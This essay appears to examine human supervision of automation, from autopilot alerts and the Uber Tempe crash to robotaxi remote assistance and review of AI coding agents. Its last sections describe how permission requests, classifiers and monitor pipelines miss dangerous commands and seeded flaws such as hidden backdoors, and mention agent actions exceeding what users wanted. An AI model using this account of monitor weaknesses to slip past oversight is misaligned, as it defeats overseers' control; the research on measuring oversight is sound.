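|---|---|
| Trend | The correction has grown from 7° to 20° in half a minute |
| Effort | The autopilot is using 87% of its available control |
| Margin | It has 2.9° left, after which the aeroplane will roll right |
| Intention | It will try to hold 41,000 feet and the present track, without using the rudder |
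| Bank-angle alarm | Nothing, because the wings are within 3° of level |

An alarm with a fixed threshold usually monitors the quantity that the autopilot is holding steady. On Flight 006, an alarm set at 35° of bank would have sounded less than 17 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot, and it would not have indicated why the aeroplane was banking. Norman criticised designers for giving each instrument its own threshold and buzzer, which produces many unreliable alarms.

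In 1991, a crew cruising at about 31,000 feet saw failure lights for their navigation system, checked their other instruments and discovered that they were in a steep bank. They lost nearly 10,000 feet before recovering. Investigators found that an autopilot failure could roll the aeroplane so slowly that the crew might barely feel it. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation* (2001) cites this incident and concludes that manufacturers cannot rely on pilots to sense such problems from the aeroplane's behaviour. It advises manufacturers to consider an alert before the autopilot disengages.

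The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), which advises manufacturers on how to get autopilots approved, calls this "Bark before Bite". It recommends alerting the crew to conditions that could make the aeroplane lurch when the autopilot disengages, such as staying out of trim. This is still an alarm, but it can sound as the autopilot's correction grows, before the aeroplane banks. On Flight 006, an alert at 80 per cent of the autopilot's limit would have sounded at least a minute and 40 seconds before the captain disconnected it.

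One commenter on the 2001 policy feared that pilots would depend on the alert and monitor the aeroplane less. The FAA replied that alerts were meant to add to the crew's vigilance, but that intention doesn't show how pilots will use them. Some pilots often make the altitude callout only after hearing the chime, which suggests that the commenter had a point. However, an occasional late callout does little harm, whereas a crew without an alert may learn of a masked fault only when the aeroplane rolls over.

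Others warned that some of the proposed alert conditions occur in normal flight and would cause frequent nuisance alarms. The FAA agreed that manufacturers would have to design alerts carefully. An alert at 30 per cent of the limit would have given the crew of Flight 006 at least 40 more seconds, but it would presumably also sound on many flights with nothing seriously wrong.

A continuous display does not require choosing an alert threshold, but it helps only if somebody looks at it. The captain of Flight 006 did not look at the bank indicator, so he might not have looked at a margin indicator either. It therefore makes sense to combine the display, which helps a pilot who is looking for the cause of a problem, with an alert to get the attention of a pilot who is not.

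### Displays that show physical constraints

Designers cannot create a display or alarm for every fault, because there will be some they didn't anticipate. Norman said that any competent programmer could make an autopilot report a growing correction or a particular kind of fuel loss, but that nobody knew how to do this for faults in general.

Ecological displays are a partial answer. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed the approach around 1990 for industrial plants. The display shows the physical laws that the process must obey, such as the conservation of mass and energy, so that the operator can see when something breaks them. For fuel, the law is simple:

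unexplained loss = fuel loaded − fuel burned − fuel remaining

The unexplained loss should stay near zero throughout a flight. A display could draw the fuel burned and the fuel remaining as two blocks that together fill a bar representing the fuel loaded. A leak, a faulty gauge or an unforeseen fault would open a gap in the bar, since the display does not need to identify the cause. The same display for each tank would have revealed the 1987 leak, because the level in tank 3 should not change when no engine is drawing from it.

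On Flight 006, the autopilot was set to hold 41,000 feet, but at the aeroplane's weight, its long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet. The engines could not supply enough power to maintain both height and speed, so the aeroplane slowed. The flight engineer had to look up the three-engine altitude in a chart. A display of available and required power could have shown the crew at once that they needed to descend.

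Researchers have tested ecological displays mainly on a small simulated plant called DURESS, in which operators use pumps, valves and heaters to keep two tanks of water at the right level and temperature. Operators with an ecological display generally diagnosed faults more accurately than those with a conventional display of the equipment's settings. But the plant is much simpler than an airliner, and its designers knew all the laws governing it. Ecological displays also depend on sensors, and because of small measurement errors the sums never balance exactly, so the operator still has to judge how large a gap matters.

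A display that makes the work easy can also leave the operator with little understanding of the plant. Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had people operate DURESS regularly for six months. Those who thought about the feedback from the ecological display came to understand the plant well. Others learned to follow the shapes on the screen without understanding what they represented, and performed poorly. A plant owner could check for this in training by turning off part of the display and asking operators to explain what the process is doing.

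### Solving the problem together

More broadly, Norman hoped that people and machines would discuss a problem as a good crew does. He cites Edwin Hutchins, who studied navigation teams on US Navy ships. Near land, several sailors measure the directions of landmarks and call them out, while others record them and plot the ship's position on a chart. Because the sailors hear one another's reports, they stay informed, can catch one another's mistakes, and learn jobs they will later do themselves.

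This talk is meaningful work because the person with the chart needs each direction, and it keeps the others attentive as a side effect. A voice that made conversation only to keep a pilot awake would be a contrived task, more like the chimes that the MIT students heard.

In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out ten challenges in making automation a "team player". Team members must be able to predict and direct one another, make their own condition and intentions clear, notice when others are struggling, agree on goals and manage one another's attention. All of this rests on a basic agreement to work together, which includes warning the others before dropping out. An autopilot gives no such warning when it silently corrects for ice until it reaches the limit of its control and disengages, leaving the pilot with an aeroplane that is out of trim and close to a stall. The FAA described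 this sequence as a known danger.

On Flight 006, a cooperative system might have announced that it was using most of its control to hold the wings level. It could have suggested uneven thrust as the cause and proposed left rudder and a descent. The crew could have added that the restart had failed and asked the system to begin descending. They would then have been working on the whole problem, whereas in fact the captain was working on the airspeed and the flight engineer on the engine.

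Sharing a diagnosis is riskier than sharing an observation. During the dive, the flight engineer told the captain that the other three engines had also lost thrust. The engines were running at or near idle, and the NTSB concluded that they had never stopped. The aeroplane still had electrical power, which should have made him doubt his diagnosis. The second officer in the fuel-leak case reported only that two facts didn't fit together, and this led him to go to the window and the captain to check the cockpit.

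A machine's diagnosis can be wrong in the same way, and its operators may accept it without checking. Explanations from AI agents also have this problem. A designer can reduce the risk by having the machine give the observation first, then its suggested cause, and then something the crew can check themselves, such as a generator reading for a suspected engine failure. This takes longer, so an urgent warning should begin with the action the pilot needs to take.

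More conversation also means more interruptions. Norman warned that a badly designed system would become a nagging "back-seat driver", and pilots already miss callouts when other duties require them to talk. Suppose a system makes one remark an hour and a serious masked fault occurs once in 100,000 flying hours. Even if the system never misses a fault, 99,999 of every 100,000 remarks will concern something minor. Pilots will learn to ignore the remarks unless they are useful in themselves, for example in planning fuel or choosing an altitude. Remarks should also wait while the crew is busy, unless the margin is shrinking quickly.

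Norman planned a formal experiment on his two imagined flights, and the Dutch icing scenario would suit it. Researchers could give pilots a silent autopilot, one with a margin display, one that remarks on its growing correction, or a human co-pilot who flies by hand. If spoken remarks cut the share of pilots who noticed the ice only at the stall from 40 per cent with the silent autopilot to 10 per cent, a trial with about 32 pilots in each group would have a good chance of showing the difference. The pilots should also fly long stretches in which the system makes remarks but nothing is wrong, so that researchers can see whether they still listen when the ice begins to form.

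## Attention alarms and second operators in partly automated cars

The crew of Flight 006 had more than two minutes to notice that their autopilot was reaching its limit, but someone supervising an automatic car may have two seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo with an experimental driving system from the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber had put an operator in the driver's seat to take over in such an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

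### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the operator's duties. She had to watch the road and the driving system, hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and take control in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

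A camera inside the car recorded where she looked. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of road where the crash happened one lap later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She looked down for the last time six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

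The driving system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other, and each time it discarded the record of where she had been. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and so that the operator could take over. After that second it sounded an alert, which left the operator 0.2 seconds to respond.

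An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, the pedestrian was in plain view under the streetlights, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car short of her. The Volvo's own emergency braking would very likely have stopped it in time too, but Uber had switched that system off during automatic driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Without any help from the driver, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

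### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The second sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting events of interest. Once the tablet made note-taking easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. That person had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The NTSB criticised the change because the second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties.

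The second operator's notes were meaningful work, since Uber used them to improve the system, but taking them required looking at a laptop. I suspect the colleague's presence mattered more than having a second person watch the road, because few people would play a television show beside someone who might report them.

A second person watching the road helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. If two people each miss a quarter of hazards and their lapses are unrelated, only about 6 per cent of hazards will get past both. But two people who are talking to each other, or relying on each other, tend to miss the same ones. On the airline flights Berman observed, even captains missed most of their first officers' departures from procedure.

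Uber could have found the problem by watching its recordings, but it seldom did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's videos before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automatic mode and had won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

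Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It put two people in each car again and made the passenger responsible for taking notes and watching the road as a backup. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The old limit was ten hours of driving. A new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who checked the video.

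Uber made these changes together, so no one can tell from its experience how much each one helped. It also left the Volvo's emergency braking on and improved its own software. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which would have saved the pedestrian regardless of what the operator was doing.

### Forty minutes of simulated driving

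Taking away the phone would not have solved the whole problem. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested people whose only task was to watch for hazards. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's release, *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), 22 young adults sat for 40 minutes in a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. They passed vehicles stopped at intersections and had to press a button on the steering wheel when one was in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect.

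The drivers detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, and their reactions slowed. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, as people usually do after a laboratory vigilance task.

The same researchers then tested 60 drivers while varying how demanding the task was. In simulated fog, a stopped car came into view for about a third of a second every two or four seconds, and about one in 19 was dangerous because it stuck out into the driver's lane. Drivers missed more of the dangerous cars when cars appeared more often or on an unpredictable side of the road. Detection fell mainly between the first ten minutes and the second. False alarms fell too, and drivers became less able to tell dangerous cars from safe ones and more reluctant to report a danger. Some of this reluctance may have come from the practice drive, in which one car in ten was dangerous.

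The researchers concluded that monitoring overloads drivers. If so, a contrived task would add to the overload. But detection did not decline significantly faster under the heavier load, although resource theory predicts that it should. Also, few real drivers have to make 15 or 30 split-second judgements a minute. Cabrall et al. (2016) had already found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in published studies of driving vigilance, and large differences between simulator and road experiments.

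The size of the decline on a real motorway is therefore uncertain, though automation does seem to make it worse, as Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024) concluded in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*. In the experiment with 60 drivers, the researchers had taken away phones and watches, so the decline there did not come from drivers turning to other activities. In Tempe, the operator had become complacent and largely stopped checking. An attention alarm might correct that, but it can do much less for someone who is looking at the road and failing to take it in.

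### Torque sensors and gaze cameras

Carmakers first checked on drivers through the steering wheel. A sensor in the steering column measures the twisting force, or torque, from the driver's hands. If it detects too little for a set time, the car shows a message, then sounds a warning, and may then slow down or switch off the automatic steering. As with the timers in train cabs, the driver can pass the check without looking outside. A weight hung on the wheel may also pass it. A driver who is watching the road but resting a hand too lightly on the wheel still gets a warning.

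A gaze camera, usually on the steering column or dashboard, films the driver's face under infrared light. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and starts a timer when that direction is outside the area defined as the road. The system can detect a driver who keeps one hand on the wheel while reading a phone on their lap.

| What the driver is doing | Torque sensor | Gaze camera |
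|---|---|---|
| Watching the road with hands off the wheel | Warns | Does not warn |
| Holding the wheel and looking down at a phone | Does not warn | Warns after a few seconds |
| Holding the wheel and a phone at eye level | Does not warn | May not warn |
| Facing the road while thinking of something else | Does not warn | Does not warn |

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, published criteria for these escalating warnings in 2024. For a good rating, a car must give two kinds of warning, such as a message and a sound, within 15 seconds. It must add a third kind or begin to slow before 20 seconds, and it must begin to slow by 35 seconds at the latest. Of the first 14 systems the institute rated, one was acceptable and none was good. A car that meets the criteria for a good rating could still travel about 470 metres at 70 mph before the driver had received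 both warnings.

The Tempe record allows a rough test of faster alarms. The operator looked down six seconds before the impact, and the car needed full braking by about two seconds before it. An alarm after two seconds of looking away would have left her two seconds to look up, understand and brake. A three-second alarm would have left her one second, and a four-second alarm none. The three-second alarm had a better chance of preventing the crash earlier in the trip, because it would have sounded seven times in the last three minutes and a supervisor who received reports of those alarms could have called her in.

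### Better responses or only better compliance

A driver may respond well if an alarm gets them to look up in time. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene that was either hazardous or harmless. How long they had looked away did not affect how often or how fast they detected an imminent hazard. The researchers think that such hazards capture attention automatically. However, participants only had to press a button, which is easier than choosing between braking and swerving. The results also do not cover hazards that a driver must anticipate, such as a car about to pull out.

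On the road, there is stronger evidence that drivers comply with attention alarms than that the alarms keep them attentive. In another 2024 study, the IIHS had 14 people use Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They triggered 3,858 warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, and they soon learned to do so before the warnings escalated. Like the German train drivers with their pedal, they had learned to make the response the device required, but a nudge does not show whether the driver has looked at the road.

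Cameras that monitor drivers can still miss inattention. In March 2026 the NTSB (2026) published findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while a camera monitors them. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into stationary vehicles at highway speed. According to CNN (2026), neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, and the monitoring systems had missed glances away from the road.

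The driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also blamed distraction, probably by a phone, and attributed that distraction to overreliance on the automation. An attention alarm is a poor defence against drunkenness, but the investigators also criticised the alarm, which they said "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement" (quoted in Collision Repair Mag). Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that such systems cannot distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking in the same direction at a phone held up in front of their face.

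The NTSB recommended better detection of distraction, federal performance standards and changes to BlueCruise. It cannot enforce its recommendations, and it had already asked six manufacturers in 2017 for better ways to sense drivers' engagement. Ford said it would seriously consider the new recommendations, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had three BlueCruise investigations open, according to CBT News.

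Two fatal crashes cannot show how often the alarms work, because nobody investigates drives in which a chime made the driver look up in time. A manufacturer could find out by randomly varying the warning delay across its customers' cars, within the range regulators allow, and comparing how often the cars have to brake hard at the last moment. Counting warnings alone would not be enough, because drivers can reduce the number of warnings by learning their timing.

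### Sharing the steering wheel

A carmaker can also keep the driver steering. In shared steering, a motor turns the wheel towards the path that the machine prefers while the driver holds the same wheel, so each can feel what the other is doing. If θ is the angle of the wheel and θₘ the angle the machine wants, a simple version applies a torque of

T = K(θₘ − θ)

where K is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose K is 0.2 newton-metres per degree and the driver wants to steer 10 degrees away from the machine's choice. Ignoring the tyres' own resistance, the driver has to hold against 2 newton-metres, or 4 if the designer doubles K. Stiff guidance keeps a drowsy driver in the lane but makes an alert driver work harder to overrule a mistake.

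The driver's work is meaningful here because it changes where the car goes. The wheel also gives the driver the feedback that Norman wanted from an autopilot, much as the moving control column did for the Dutch pilots who held it while ice built up.

Griffiths and Gillespie tested the idea in 2005 with 11 people in a driving simulator. The guidance improved lane following by at least 30 per cent and reduced the drivers' need to look at the road by 29 per cent. Needing to look less is a benefit while the guidance is correct, but it becomes a danger if drivers are looking elsewhere when the guidance is wrong.

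In 2015, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared continuous guidance with guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the centre of the lane. Their 32 drivers stayed closer to the centre with continuous guidance and were more satisfied with it. Both kinds prevented large errors. But when the researchers switched the guidance off without warning, drivers who had received it continuously steered worse for a short time, while those who had received it only when they strayed did not. The force drivers applied also varied more with continuous guidance, which suggests that they sometimes resisted it.

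Occasional guidance therefore looks safer where the automation may suddenly cut out. But it leaves nearly all the steering to the driver, which removes much of the reason to buy an automated car. Shared steering alone also doesn't address braking, and a driver can hold the wheel and feel it move while reading a phone.

### Stopping safely and asking for help

Companies that run driverless taxis no longer rely on a person in the car to watch continuously. When the car cannot continue, it has to bring itself to what US regulators call a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. It can then contact a remote assistant, who answers a question or suggests a path. Unlike the drone operators, the assistant does not have to keep watching in case something happens.

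This requires much more of the machine. It has to detect a problem early enough to stop, even after losing a sensor or its connection to the assistant. Uber's system would not have done so in time. It tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without registering a problem, and a request for help 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A stationary vehicle on a fast road can be hit, as happened in the BlueCruise crashes. In October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over to the side of the road.

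A collision in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 shows what a human assistant does when a driverless car brakes by itself. A taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, hit a child near a school at 17 mph or less after it had begun to brake. The child reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. The assistant had no time to take part in the braking.

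Even when the car requests help in time, the assistant can give the wrong answer. Also in January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no. The NTSB found that the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Other vehicles had passed the bus before the assistant replied, which may have made the scene look normal.

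This assistant received a question about a particular object at a definite moment, rather than waiting hours for a rare signal. But an assistant who joins a scene in the middle has poor situation awareness, sees the scene only through a camera, and may feel pressure to get the car moving. Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process, but an assistant has no similar chance to prepare.

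Wrongly passing a school bus is also much worse than waiting needlessly. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the car should go only when the chance that the signals are active is below about one in 1,000. A single "no" from a hurried person can hardly justify that much confidence. Waymo could require two assistants to agree before a car passes a bus, or keep the car stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm.

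Most of the school bus cases raise a different worry, because remote assistance cannot prevent a violation if the software rates its decision as high-confidence and does not request help. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. The violations continued after a software update, and federal investigators were looking into another from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. An attentive driver in the car might at least have braked.

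Requests can also arrive together. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists about 3,067 Waymo cars with the fifth-generation system. If each car sent one question an hour and an answer took 30 seconds, about 26 assistants would be busy on average. If every car asked once in ten minutes, Waymo would need more than 150 assistants. A similar surge happened in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. By Waymo's account, its cars sent so many requests for confirmation that the answers came late, and the delays added to the congestion.

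School Bus Fleet reports that by early 2026 a Senate investigation had raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use these assistants. Regulators could ask each company for its error rate on questions where a mistake could injure someone, and for how long cars wait for an answer at the busiest times. To measure the errors, a company could mix recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' live requests. It would need many of these scenes, because a team that answered 300 without a mistake could still have a true error rate of nearly 1 per cent.

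## Approval requests and planted errors in the supervision of AI agents

Waymo's remote assistants answer a question when a car cannot continue by itself. Programmers who use AI agents do similar work, but they may get dozens or hundreds of requests a day. An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little direction. A coding agent, for example, reads a project's files, writes code, runs commands and tests the result. It stops before some steps to request permission. The person who set the task approves or refuses each request, corrects the agent if it goes wrong, and decides at the end whether to accept the work.

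An agent's developer chooses which steps need permission. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a set of technical limits on where it can write and whether it can reach the internet. Codex needs approval to go beyond those limits, and the user can approve an action once or allow that type of action for the whole session.

Answering an approval request is meaningful work because the agent acts on the answer. But when the answer is nearly always yes, approving can become as automatic as releasing the pedal in a train cab.

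### Why people approve almost everything

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "approval fatigue" to mean that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. At the time, users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of permission requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

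A high approval rate does not prove that anyone is tired, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and catches every danger approves 99.9 per cent of them, while one who reads nothing and approves everything has a rate of 100 per cent. At 100 requests a day, their answers would differ about once in ten working days. OpenAI has a separate AI system that reviews Codex's requests in place of the user. On a sample of the company's own traffic from March 2026, this system approved 99.1 per cent of requests, a higher share than Anthropic's users approved, even though it cannot get bored.

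Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers a study by Anthropic, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. Experienced users may supervise better by watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but their interruptions show only the problems they noticed.

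### One dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out what people miss when reviewing an AI agent's permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no harm.

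The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI model that blocks actions if they look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and it blocked 89 per cent of them.

Human approval would have added very little to the classifier. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The testers apparently tended to miss the same commands as the classifier, so a person and a machine checking the same request are not two independent safeguards.

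Detection also got worse during a session. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles the vigilance decrement, but people who click quickly get through more requests, so their greater share of the later decisions could explain part of the fall.

The test probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and someone who knows the environment is disposable has less reason to refuse. Without their false-alarm rate, it is also impossible to tell whether they missed the danger or recognised it and judged it acceptable. Anthropic ran the study itself and used the results to justify making the classifier the default for several subscription plans in August 2026.

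It also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways.

### Thirty-six programmers and 71 hidden defects

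Reviewing finished work takes longer and requires more knowledge than refusing a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of review with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code with a visible defect in two, and code with a hidden defect in two. The code with a visible defect failed the compulsory tests, while the code with a hidden defect passed them but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

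The participants found and fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In one task, the agent had to add up what a member owed, but its code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Most people who missed a defect had checked something. The table shows how far their checking went in the first three tasks and the last three.

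| What the participant did | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Many participants ran the supplied example again or told the agent to check its own code. In five cases, a participant produced output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant. A company that recorded only whether its reviewers ran extra checks would give nearly all of these participants the highest score.

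Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant said that failing a task made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. The improvement fits the older finding that feedback helps people stay attentive, but everyone received feedback, so practice may explain it equally well. The suspicion was justified, since a third of the tasks had a hidden defect. Reviewers who rarely encounter defects would probably miss a larger share of them, as baggage screeners do when weapons are rare.

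Dissanayake and colleagues also asked whether a visible failure makes people more careful with the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers see this as tentative evidence that a failure makes people more attentive only briefly, but the drop is too steep for that explanation alone. If the effect had worn off, detection should have returned to about 39 per cent, the rate for hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same round. Only six people had the sequence with the correct task in between, so chance or the difficulty of their tasks may account for much of the difference.

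### Confidence, activity and detection

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had found the defect. They rated their confidence four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. Among the 16 people who fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was almost a point higher for the task they got right.

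Participants also spent more of the task without typing when they fixed a defect (62 per cent) than when they missed it (43 per cent), presumably because they were reading and thinking. A timer that reset with every keystroke, as some train timers do when the driver moves a control, would therefore tend to warn the people who were reviewing carefully. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably show who had found a defect. Time was a better sign, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, but some of the extra time went into the fixing.

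More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Interviews help to explain these results, but they show only what people remember and are willing to admit. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said that they deliberately skipped checks when little was at stake, while others noticed only when something went wrong that they had stopped checking. One became more careful after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu separately interviewed experienced developers, some of whom treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its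 tests. Anyone who made the second assumption would miss the hidden defects.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising an agent weakens the abilities that supervision requires. The user has to pursue a goal while also monitoring the agent, which produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so approving becomes a habit. Because the agent does the underlying work, the user also gets less practice at that work and becomes worse at judging it.

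They add that the damage could spread to the agent, because developers often train AI models on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as signs of success, training will favour work that is easy to approve over work that is correct.

The paper argues from other people's research, and the evidence is uneven. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, which supports the claim about fatigue. Loss of skill over months is harder to show, and much of the evidence for it comes from tasks other than supervising agents, such as a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI help. The training loop is a possibility that nobody has yet demonstrated from start to finish.

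Mitchell and colleagues propose a long list of remedies and recommend combining several:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents the changes together, instead of requesting approval for each step.
- Automatic checks deal with anything that needs no human judgement.
- Employers plant known errors, which the authors call canaries, and give reviewers a break or more training if they miss them.
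- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The reviewer is someone who does not benefit from approving the work, and managers drop output targets that discourage scrutiny.

They warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers may also start working to improve their scores rather than their reviews. For example, if a manager treats long review times as a sign of care, reviewers can leave a page open without reading it.

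The paper answers three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. The coding study partly supports both sides. Participants improved within an hour or two when they could see their results, but frequent users of agents were no better at finding defects. Adaptation may therefore depend on feedback, which ordinary use seldom provides when an error stays hidden.

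Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records of the agent's work will solve the problem. But they point out that a tired user will not read an explanation carefully either, and that a persuasive one can make a wrong answer harder to reject. No display can make up for a session that is too long or a reviewer who does not understand the work.

The third objection is that AI systems will become reliable enough to need no overseer. The paper's reply is that nobody has shown this and that current rules still require oversight. A harder question for the paper is why a person should approve individual actions if a classifier catches six times as many dangerous ones. Anthropic's own analysis of the classifier suggests an answer. An early version missed 17 per cent of a set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the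 misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user is the best person to say whether they agreed, so a permission request is better used to ask that than to ask whether a routine command looks safe.

### Seeding flaws to test the reviewers

AI companies also supervise thousands of agents that work on the companies' own research and software. There is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). In November 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, proposed that companies measure this by placing deliberate flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden way in for an attacker. The companies would then report the share that gets past both the AI monitors and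 the human reviewers (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*).

People see very little of this work directly. AI monitors read the records of what agents have done and flag suspicious ones. At Anthropic, the monitors flag about 100,000 records a week, and after further automatic filtering, people review about 50. A flaw therefore has to get through several stages before anyone can recognise it. If m is the share of flaws that the monitors flag, f the share of those that the filter passes on to a person, and h the share of those that the person recognises, then the share that people catch is

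D = m × f × h

Suppose the monitors flag 90 per cent of the flaws, the filter passes on half of those, and reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the ones they see. Reviewers then catch 36 per cent of all the flaws. Even perfect reviewers would catch only 45 per cent, so a company that looked only at the 36 per cent figure might retrain its reviewers when it should fix the filter.

The proposal also leaves open how to count a flaw that a monitor flags but no person opens. In this example, about 10 per cent of flaws get through if a flag counts as catching them, and 64 per cent if a person has to recognise them. Companies would need to report each stage separately for their results to be comparable.

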